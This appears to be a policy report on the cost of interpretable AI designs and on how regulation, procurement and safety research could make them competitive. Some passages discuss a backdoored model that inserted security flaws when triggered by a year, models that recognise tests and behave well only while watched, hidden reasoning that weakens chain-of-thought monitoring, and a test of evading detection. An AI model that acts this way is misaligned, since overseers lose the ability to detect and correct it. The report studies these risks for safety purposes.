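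Nobody can yet estimate those savings, because AI has no equivalent of the 70% finding. The seL4 and xv6 projects could count the bugs that their proofs exposed. For sparse and concept-based models, researchers have measured how small the circuits are or how well the labels fit, but not how many harmful actions a readable model would have prevented. Developers would have the kind of evidence that Microsoft and Google had in 2019 and 2020 if a study of many real AI failures measured what share a readable design would have let them catch before release. Such a study would be harder than counting memory bugs, because an engineer can point to the cause of each memory bug in the code, but often nobody can find the cause of a dense model's failure.

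## Could regulation or public procurement make these designs competitive?

Regulation could offset a small interpretability tax, but no major AI law is designed to. The laws aimed at leading developers mostly require documents, tests, incident reports and audits, and a developer can meet all of these requirements with a dense model. Governments also buy too little AI to cover a 10- or 100-fold tax on their own. The best prospect is a language model whose work goes through a checker, because that design costs little extra and fits how regulators already approve safety-critical software.

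### How a rule or a purchase could offset the tax

In the earlier game between two developers, a firm that switched alone lost $a = 3$ billion dollars by falling behind and saved only $h = 1$ billion in accidents. A government could make up the difference in several ways:

$$h + p + s + b > a$$

Here $p$ is the extra liability or fines the firm expects if it keeps a dense model, $s$ is a subsidy for switching, and $b$ is the extra profit from buyers who insist on an interpretable model.

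Suppose a dense model also does $3 billion of damage a year to outsiders, who currently bear the loss. A law that made the firm pay for that damage would raise the left side to 4, and the firm would switch. An insurer could charge the firm for expected damage in advance and offer a discount for a safer design. To set the discount, the insurer would have to know how much safer the design is, but interpretable models have no accident record from which to estimate this.

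Liability rules could also discourage interpretable designs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, note that claimants must still prove a defect, damage and causation. An interpretable model might make causation easier to prove, so its developer could lose a case that the developer of a dense model would win.

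A subsidy pays for research, so the government bears the loss if it fails. With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a certain amount if the product works, so the developer bears the risk of failure.

Regulation can instead require every developer to switch, which reduces $a$ to about zero. A design standard would prescribe how to build the model, for example by requiring 99.9% of its weights to be zero. A performance standard would prescribe a result, for example that an examiner can predict how editing a component will change the output. Either standard can be combined with certification, an independent check before the model is sold.

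Performance standards let engineers choose the design, but the result must be measurable. If a standard covers behaviour, such as how often a model gives harmful answers, a dense model with good filters may pass. If it covers interpretability, regulators need a definition, and researchers still disagree about whether a small circuit amounts to understanding.

### How emission limits produced the catalytic converter

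US car makers once had little reason to sell cleaner cars. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* reports that Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that buyers would not choose to pay more for them. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the car makers of colluding to keep clean technology off the market. The car makers settled the case, according to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare.

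The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by the middle of the decade, although nobody knew how car makers would do it. Economists call this technology-forcing regulation. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to *Clean Air Act of 1970* by the Cry Wolf Project, which campaigns against such warnings.

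Car production continued. According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the act let car makers use any technology, and the government later delayed the deadline. Car makers introduced a catalytic converter for two of the pollutants in 1975 and one for all three in 1981. Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) adds that patenting in emissions control surged each time the limits tightened. Today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

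The rule worked partly because an inspector can measure a car's exhaust without knowing how the engine works. It also covered every new car sold in the country, so a company that fitted a converter did not lose customers to one that didn't. The act allowed fines of up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost at the time.

The technology was also closer to ready than the industry's warnings suggested. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes federal rules that, from 1974, required drivers to use unleaded petrol in new cars with converters. Car makers could keep most of their engine designs because a converter fits onto the exhaust pipe.

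A rule that forced developers to use interpretable AI could cover every model sold in a market and carry large fines, but there is no test for interpretability comparable to a car's exhaust test. Weight-sparse models would also need new chips and software. A proof checker is more like a catalytic converter, because a developer can add it to an existing model and the result is easy to test.

California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle rule required technology that was further from ready. The state had to scale the rule back because car makers could not produce compliant cars at a reasonable price, and the National Academies call it a good example of overreach. Electric cars did eventually become competitive, but much later than regulators had assumed.

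### What AI laws demand

The EU's AI Act provides the strongest enforcement powers. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them. For the most powerful models, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer could usually respond by adding safeguards to its existing network.

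The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires annual independent audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act originally required audits too, but legislators dropped the requirement after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

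The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, including any promise in the framework to use an interpretable model. But the law gives developers no reason to make that promise. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In the two-developer game, falling behind costs a thousand times the larger fine.

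| Instrument | Main demands | Can a dense model comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most powerful models, evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus annual audits from 2028 | Yes |
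| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Yes |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Optional certification by approved private bodies | Yes, if it met their criteria |

SB 813 came closest to rewarding a safer design, because it offered developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. A certifier could in principle have required interpretability, but legal protection helps an interpretable design only if a dense model can't qualify for it. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), proposed to shield developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. This would reduce the incentive to switch, because developers would pay less for accidents with dense models.

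Two other American proposals are at an earlier stage. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would license organisations to audit large developers, and that Virginia has told officials to study a similar system. These auditors could eventually develop tests of interpretability, but an audit requirement would not guarantee it.

The three state laws also put interpretable designs at a small disadvantage, because they apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. With a tax of 10, an interpretable model would cross that threshold when it was only as capable as a dense model trained with $10^{25}$ operations. A developer below the threshold would therefore have a reason to avoid the interpretable design. Legislators could correct this by dividing a model's training compute by an agreed tax before applying the threshold, or by basing the threshold on capability.

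### What could a government buyer pay for?

Procurement rules impose much the same requirements as the laws. US guidance of April 2025 directed federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, keep people in charge, and avoid contracts that would make it hard to change supplier. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions affecting the public. A supplier can meet all of these requirements with a dense model.

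Governments are small customers for the leading developers. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. By August 2026 the company had annualized revenue of over $40 billion, according to The Business Times. Even if the department had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would be less than 0.5% of this revenue. Civilian agencies had even less influence as paying customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic offered their assistants to these agencies for $1 in 2025.

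A government that wanted an equally capable interpretable model would have to pay for extra training as well as extra computing for each answer. Let $q$ be the buyer's normal annual bill and $K$ the cost of the computing used to train the dense model. In the price example given earlier, computing made up 40% of the bill. If nobody else buys the interpretable model, the premium as a share of the normal bill is

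$$(T-1)\left(0.4 + \frac{K}{q}\right)$$

The table assumes that $K$ is $1 billion, that the buyer pays for the training within a year and that the tax $T$ is the same for training and use.

| Normal annual bill | Tax of 1.1 | Tax of 10 | Tax of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $108 million (54%) | $9.7 billion (4,860%) | $107 billion (53,460%) |
| $5 billion | $300 million (6%) | $27 billion (540%) | $297 billion (5,940%) |
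| $40 billion | $1.7 billion (4%) | $153 billion (383%) | $1.7 trillion (4,208%) |

One department could cover a tax of 1.1, although it would pay 50% more. If governments, banks and hospitals pooled $5 billion of orders, the premium would fall to 6%. At a tax of 10, the premium would be 383% even if the bill were as large as OpenAI's entire revenue, because each answer would need ten times the computing. At a tax of 100, the developer probably could not get enough chips at any price.

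Pooling helps much more if the tax falls mainly on training, as it does for the ParityTransformer. With a tax of 8 on training and 1.22 on use, the premium is 149% for a buyer with a $5 billion bill but only 26% for a group with a $40 billion bill. A purchase commitment could therefore make an activation-sparse model affordable if a large share of the market joined and the training tax stayed at 8 for much larger models. It could not make a weight-sparse model affordable.

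A government that wants verified software needs much less money. It can require a proof with each critical component it buys, and the supplier can produce the proof with an ordinary dense model. DARPA's quadcopter project was a small purchase of this kind.

### Aviation as a test market

Aviation already has the strict assurance rules that a purchase commitment would be meant to imitate. For aircraft software, regulators accept a standard called DO-178C. It sets five levels of rigour, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. At the stricter levels, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise all of it.

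Neural networks fit this system badly. The program that runs a network may be only a few loops that multiply matrices, so engineers can easily trace and test every line. But the network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and engineers can't point to a written requirement that explains why a weight has a particular value.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, responded by limiting where companies can use machine learning. Under its 2024 guidance, it will initially accept systems trained on labelled examples only below the two strictest levels, and systems that learn from unlabelled data only at the fourth level, D. It plans to review these limits as it gains experience. EASA asks for explanations suited to engineers, investigators and pilots, but accepts that people may not always be able to open the "AI black box" and allows other ways to manage the remaining risk.

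Aviation researchers have found a design that fits strict rules. ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, chooses its advice from a table of possible encounters, but the table is too big for current aircraft computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compressed simplified versions of the table in this way:

1. They trained a small neural network to reproduce the advice in the table.
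2. They ran the network on every entry and compared its answers with the originals.
3. They stored the entries it got wrong in a much smaller table of exceptions.
4. In flight, the system would look in the exceptions first and use the network only if it found nothing there.

In the best configurations, the network was right for at least 97% of the table's entries and the exceptions covered the rest, so the combined system gives the right answer for every entry. This does not by itself ensure right answers for situations between entries. The combined system was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the original table for turning advice and more than ten times smaller for climbing and descending.

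People can rely on this result without understanding the network. The design works because someone had already calculated the right answer for every entry. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, and for many of them nobody could say which answer is right. Christensen and colleagues' design could therefore be used in other small control systems but not scaled up to a general language model.

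*Why We Should Trust the Autonomous Flying Machine*, an article in the trade publication Autonomy Global, claims that aviation policy encourages neurosymbolic designs because certification requires auditable systems. EASA's latest draft guidance gives this claim only limited support. EASA (2026) added symbolic AI to the guidance in June, along with reinforcement learning and advanced automation. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft, symbolic systems that draw their own conclusions also need new kinds of assurance. The draft also says that no one can currently certify artificial general intelligence.

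The rules for engineering tools are more promising. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA wrote that an AI tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A company could therefore use a dense language model to write flight software and a proof, then have an approved checker verify the proof. A supplement to DO-178C already lets formal proofs replace some tests. The market could grow beyond aviation, because makers of cars and medical devices could use similar checkers.

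Regulators could also give developers less reason to pay for interpretability if they more widely accepted statistical evidence when approving opaque systems. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems this way, without looking inside them. This approach would suit a system with a well-defined job and known operating conditions.

### The case against mandating an architecture

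A regulator could easily choose the wrong design. A 2025 law requiring weight sparsity would have committed developers to a tax of at least 100. It might also have discouraged work on activation sparsity, for which Mack and colleagues reported a far smaller tax within a year.

Supporters could reply that the law can require a result instead of a particular method, and let regulators raise the standard as designs improve, as the emission limits did. This would require a test of interpretability, which does not yet exist, but governments could pay researchers to develop one before writing the rule.

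Work might also move abroad. If one country imposed a tax of 10, its developers would fall about ten months behind foreign rivals with the same budget. A government that sees AI as a military contest is unlikely to accept that delay, and the Trump administration has strongly opposed even the states' existing AI laws.

A rule can reduce this problem by covering all models sold in a jurisdiction, including foreign ones. The US emission limits covered imported cars, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models are accessible there, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A foreign developer would have to comply or give up those customers. But it could keep selling dense models elsewhere, and people could still download open ones. A mandate with a large tax would therefore need agreement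 between the main AI-producing countries.

### Meeting the letter of the rule

Developers might also comply in ways that make a model no easier to understand. If a rule required a concept bottleneck, a developer could route most of the information through unlabeled concepts. If it required 99.9% of weights to be zero, a developer could make the network much wider and use the nonzero weights in ways nobody can follow.

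Burnat and Davidson's model explains why a developer might do this. A developer decides how easy its product is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. Customers buy the product only if it meets a required minimum of auditability, and they then decide how closely to monitor it. The regulator can punish the developer only if there is evidence of harm. The developer does no more than the minimum, because making the product easier to audit costs money and increases the risk of punishment. It sets its effort to prevent harm at

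$$e = \frac{F}{k}\,(H + \Delta)$$

where $F$ is the penalty and $k$ reflects the cost of prevention. $H$ is the developer's exposure through its own records and its customers' monitoring, and $\Delta$ is its exposure through independent audits that it does not control.

In the paper's made-up example, the chance of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing. If customers find it hard to change supplier, they monitor less, because they can do little with what they find. The developer then spends too little, and the chance of harm is 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers that to 27%, and adding strong audits lowers it to zero. The audits account for most of the reduction. According to the formulas, audits less than half as strong would eliminate the harm even if customers could not easily leave.

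Under the theory, developers have another reason not to build interpretable models voluntarily, because such models are easier to audit. The theory also supports a mandate, since its formulas imply that raising the minimum auditability from 0.2 to about 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1, would eliminate the harm without any independent audits. But this result depends on the rule measuring real auditability, which a developer relying on unlabelled concepts would avoid. The formulas also leave out competition between developers, so they do not include a developer's losses from falling behind.

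Burnat and Davidson regard independent audits as the strongest remedy, but warn that audits can also become a formality if auditors and developers both benefit from appearing rigorous. In Illinois the developer hires its own auditor, who must be independent and competent. A regulator could make the auditor more independent by choosing it and guaranteeing it access to the model's weights and training records.

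In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution properly only while the test was running. Independent researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model that recognises its tests could likewise behave well only while being tested. This is a reason to require some access to a model's internal workings even when its behaviour meets every standard.

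## Could safety research lower the cost, or make a switch unnecessary?

Safety research can make parts of a dense model easier to interpret for much less than a switch would cost, though this has so far worked mostly in small models or small pieces of large ones. Researchers can also study a dense model after training, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. They can find particular problems cheaply with these methods, but can't yet show that a frontier model is free of dangerous behaviour, so the methods make a switch less urgent but not unnecessary.

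### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to become products, so they tried using one as a readable guide to an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges between the two models, one before each attention block and each feed-forward block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back.

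Accurate translation is not enough, because two models could agree at each bridge and still compute things differently in between. The researchers therefore also ran mixtures of the two models. In some, the dense model processes the text up to some block, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining blocks. Others run in the reverse order. Training adjusts the sparse model until the mixtures' next-token predictions nearly match those of the dense model alone. A four-layer model has eight blocks and so $2^8 = 256$ possible mixtures, so the researchers trained only on those that switch models once.

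If the bridges work, an edit that makes sense in the sparse model should have the same effect in the dense one. Suppose a channel in the sparse model has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on another. The edit to the dense model's activations is

$$\Delta h = s\,(a' - a)\,g$$

where $g$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to that channel and $s$ sets the strength of the edit, from 0 to 1.

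Gao and colleagues tried this twice on a four-layer dense model. In the first test, they gave it a Python string that opened with a double quotation mark, then edited the channel that records the type of mark to indicate a single one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In Python, a colon follows "while True" but a new line follows "return True". In the second test, editing a channel that tracks how the line began made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

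These are encouraging results on very easy tasks, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. They do not think the method could explain a whole frontier model. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusals.

That would change who pays the interpretability tax. Customers would keep using the dense model, so answers would cost no more than before. If learning the narrow subject took a share $r$ of the dense model's training compute, the developer's total training bill would be

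$$1 + rT$$

times the usual one. With $r = 0.001$, a tax of 100 would add 10% to the bill and a tax of 1,000 would double it. Nobody has measured $r$ for a subject like deception, which may draw on much of what a model knows.

### Removing connections from a finished model

Another approach is to make the dense model itself simpler after training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention. In an ordinary transformer, each token takes at least a little information from every earlier token, which makes it hard to trace where anything came from. They added a gate between each pair of tokens, which opens with probability

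$$\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors the model already uses to score how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and $\sigma$ turns their product into a number between 0 and 1. A closed gate blocks all information between the two tokens.

The training method closes as many gates as it can while keeping the loss below a set limit. It increases the pressure to close gates while the loss is under the limit and prioritizes prediction again when the loss goes over. The rest of the architecture stays the same, so a developer can start from an existing model's weights.

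| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on loss afterwards | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits. The increases are small, but making up for them would take about 10% more compute for GPT-2 and 34% more for OLMo-7B, assuming the scaling exponent of 0.060 used earlier for left-to-right models. Even 34% more compute would delay a developer by little more than a month, compared with nine months or more for the ParityTransformer.

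The circuits became much smaller. In one task, the prompt contained a string of letters and then repeated it without the last letter, which the model had to supply. Across such tasks, Draye and colleagues needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

Sparse attention shows which earlier words a prediction draws on, but not what the model does with them. The feed-forward blocks remain dense, and superposition can still mix many features in one vector. The experiments also used short texts (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo-7B), while people now give models whole books or codebases.

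Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the weights instead. They replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

A row of new units sits between $A$ and $B$. Each unit combines a few inputs into one number and passes it to a few outputs. For example, a unit might subtract input 7 from input 3 and add the result to output 5. Researchers can test what a unit does by setting it to its average value, which removes its contribution without changing any other unit's.

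A matrix usually can't be written exactly as the product of two sparse matrices, so the method uses an approximation. It runs sample text through the model and prioritizes accuracy on the activations that occur there. This takes less than 1% of the data that rival methods need to reach the same accuracy, because those methods train a replacement network. At matching accuracy, Yan and colleagues' circuits also used fewer connections. As a check, the researchers split the matrix exactly into two dense ones and concluded that the advantage did not come from the splitting alone.

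The largest model they tested was the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B, but they replaced only one of its matrices. In GPT-2 Small they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices at once. Small errors can then accumulate from layer to layer, so they fine-tuned the nonzero entries of the new sparse matrices and left the model's other parameters unchanged. Fully converting a frontier model would mean replacing far more matrices, and nobody has shown that the errors would stay manageable.

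| Method | What it preserves | Largest test | What stays hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | The dense model, unchanged | Four layers | Anything the sparse model does differently |
| Sparse attention | Nearly all of the model's performance | 7 billion parameters | The feed-forward blocks |
| Sparse weight decomposition | A close copy of the original weights | One matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model; every block of GPT-2 Small | What many of the new units mean |

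If sparse attention worked as well at frontier scale as it does in OLMo-7B, a developer could adopt it without falling far behind. The developer could also convert a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a switch. But a change this small would bring only a modest gain in understanding.

### How well can researchers explain a dense model?

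A developer could also keep the model as it is and rely on post-hoc interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field to find out whether understanding a model makes it safer. They write that many researchers assume it does, but that this assumption is largely untested.

One of the best examples of a post-hoc tool working involves a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Yet a linear probe, one of the simplest post-hoc tools, could predict from the model's activations whether the bad behaviour was about to appear. Given one prompt that triggered the behaviour and one that didn't, the probe would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. Running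 a probe takes almost no compute, so in this case a developer could have caught the problem without changing the architecture. But the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. Because a probe needs labelled examples, it cannot find a problem that nobody has thought of.

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to fill that gap, because they extract features without anyone choosing them in advance. But in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoder features did, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Barez and colleagues cite other work in which probes were better at detecting concepts, but they still recommend autoencoders for exploring what a model has learned.

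Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader criticism that year in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a large network is a complex system, and that we shouldn't expect to compress its behaviour into an explanation a person could grasp. They preferred to study broad patterns of activity across many neurons. If they are right, a weight-sparse architecture has the same problem, since its circuits for complicated behaviour would also be enormous. Their argument applies less to narrow questions. In the 2023 and 2024 example, researchers used a probe to answer a useful question without explaining the rest of the model.

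Barez and colleagues' review describes several other limits:

- Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model chose a single token. Harmful behaviour by an AI agent may unfold over thousands of tokens.
- Detailed methods are expensive. Training one kind of readable replacement for the feed-forward blocks of a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of hours of graphics-processor time.
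- In a mixture of experts, changing an activation to test its effect may also change which experts the model uses later, so researchers can't easily tell the two effects apart.
- A tool that works on test prompts may stop working on different ones without giving any sign that it has.

Even careful explanations of small networks have turned out to be incomplete. In 2023 researchers explained how some small networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. A year later, another team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team found gaps in both explanations and proposed one that filled them. These networks were tiny and their task had an exact mathematical definition, so how a frontier model treats its users is likely to be much harder to explain conclusively.

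The most serious limit for safety is that failing to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists. A team might examine a model's most active features, find no sign of deception and conclude that the model is honest, even though the relevant computation was in a part nobody examined. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of the model they covered. Studying a readable stand-in also calls for caution, because the original may produce the same outputs in another way. This problem affects bridges and, to a lesser degree, sparse weight decomposition. A model that was sparse from the start would avoid it, because the readable network would be the product.

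### Reasoning that people can read

The cheapest form of legibility in today's models is largely a by-product of making them more capable. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers can read this text, or have another model read it, for signs that the reasoning model is doing something it shouldn't.

The chain of thought is informative partly because a transformer can carry out only as many sequential steps within a single token as it has layers. A model with 60 layers that needs 600 sequential steps therefore has to pass intermediate results through text at least nine times. For difficult problems, this makes the chain of thought part of the computation. It is still only partial evidence, because much can happen within those 60 layers and the text may omit some of what influenced the answer.

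In the July 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued for protecting this property. They called it a new and fragile opportunity and warned that developers could lose it through changes in training or by adopting architectures that reason without text. They recommended that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results and consider them when choosing a design. Gizmodo notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author.

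Designs that reason in hidden states already existed. Coconut, which researchers at Meta described in 2024, feeds the model's last vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word first. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends the vectors through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. If 20 of the 60 layers in the example ran five times each, the model could take 140 steps in a row before producing a token.

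OpenAI used this technique for part of GPT-6 Astra, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn reports that the technique is attractive because looped transformers have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing in published studies. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it.

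These savings would put the tax on keeping the established design instead of on switching. If a looped model needs between a half and a tenth of the compute, a developer that keeps all its reasoning in text needs 2 to 10 times as much, which is a tax of 2 to 10. If the savings hold for training at frontier scale, that developer would fall three to ten months behind, by the formula used earlier. Readable reasoning has required little extra compute so far because the established design already provides it, but it may come to require more.

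Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, but says there are ways to strengthen it. Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

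OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported on the day of Astra's release that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two results are hard to weigh against each other, because fewer flags are reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring still works. The overview does not attribute the decline in monitorability to looping, so it cannot settle the disagreement about architecture. OpenAI says that keeping the chain of thought monitorable is a core research goal, and that the results show the importance of auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

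Daniel Kokotajlo, who had questioned how far sparse circuits would scale, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with careful technical specifications. One possible rule would limit how many steps a model may take between tokens. An auditor could check this from the model's code far more easily than they could judge whether a circuit amounts to understanding. The rule would keep reasoning in text, but developers would still have to test separately whether that text was complete and honest.

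### Could AI agents develop a better architecture?

Developing a new architecture takes years of skilled work, and AI agents can increasingly do some of it. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested the mathematical construction that made the ParityTransformer's features efficient to compute, and agents wrote most of the proofs for the xv6 kernel. Agents could also write low-level software for sparse models, test training recipes and label circuits. Gao and colleagues think sparse circuits and automated analysis would work well together, because the circuits would give an AI system simpler pieces to describe.

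Cheaper research does not by itself reduce the interpretability tax, because developers can use the same agents to improve dense models. If agents make readable designs $e_r$ times more efficient and dense designs $e_d$ times more efficient, the new tax is

$$T_{\text{new}} = T \times \frac{e_d}{e_r}$$

If the tax starts at 8 and both readable and dense designs improve threefold, it stays at 8. For the tax to fall to 4, readable designs would have to improve sixfold while dense ones improve threefold.

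There is reason to expect readable designs to improve faster, because few people have worked on them and agents may find easy gains, such as reviving the many neurons that stop working when a weight-sparse model trains. But a leading developer earns money from dense models now and will probably assign most of its agents to them. Ordinary models can also overtake a specialised project quickly, as ARIA found when it dropped its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team.

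Agents also need a clear measure of success. Loss or a benchmark score is usually enough for a dense model, but there is no equally good measure of readability. An agent told to make circuits smaller could succeed by exploiting the pruning method. In Drori's experiments, that method found a small circuit for a nonsensical task that the model had never learned. People would have to check whether the agent's results meant anything, which is the slow part of the work today.

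Training runs would also limit the speed-up, because even very good agents would need a frontier-scale run to show that a readable design works at that scale. If a project takes nine months of research and three months of training, agents that did the research ten times faster would shorten it from 12 months to about four. Speeding up the research further would save less than another month.

Agents may help sooner by examining existing models. Barez and colleagues describe systems in which a language model investigates another model, choosing among probes, circuit searches and other tools. Results so far are mixed. In one comparison, agents with current tools for reading activations had no clear advantage over agents that only questioned the model and studied its answers. Better tools might change that, and bridges or sparse attention could supply some of them.

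### What a safety case could use

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before a frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. In a safety case, developers state what has to be true for the system to be safe and give evidence for each claim, so critics can see which claims are weak.

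OpenAI had already done something similar on its own. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

A case made before training has an unusual difficulty, which is that the model does not exist yet. Nobody can probe its activations or trace its circuits. For a dense model, the developer would have to rely on other evidence:

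- Tests and probes of earlier and smaller models can show how their behaviour changed with scale, although a new ability might appear without warning.
- Isolated computers and restricted access can limit the damage if the new model behaves badly. This evidence does not depend on understanding the model.
- The developer can commit to tests during training and to stopping if the model fails them. For Astra, OpenAI required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.
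- Monitoring of the chain of thought can catch some problems as they arise, provided the new model is as easy to monitor as its predecessors.

Some architectures could add a different kind of evidence, because some facts about their design are known before training starts. A developer can state in advance how many steps the model can take between tokens, or that the system will release no proof or code until a checker accepts it. But the developer cannot promise that a weight-sparse model's circuits will be understandable, because that depends on the result of training.

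Post-hoc methods can support narrower claims, such as that a probe found no sign of a known kind of deception. Gao and colleagues suggest that a bridged sparse model trained on a subject like deception could be a valuable tool for safety cases. Evidence from inside the model is most useful when it fails in different circumstances from behavioural tests. If tests miss one dangerous model in ten and probes miss one in five, the two together miss one in 50, provided their failures are independent. If every model that passes the tests by deception also gets past the probe, the developer still misses one in ten.
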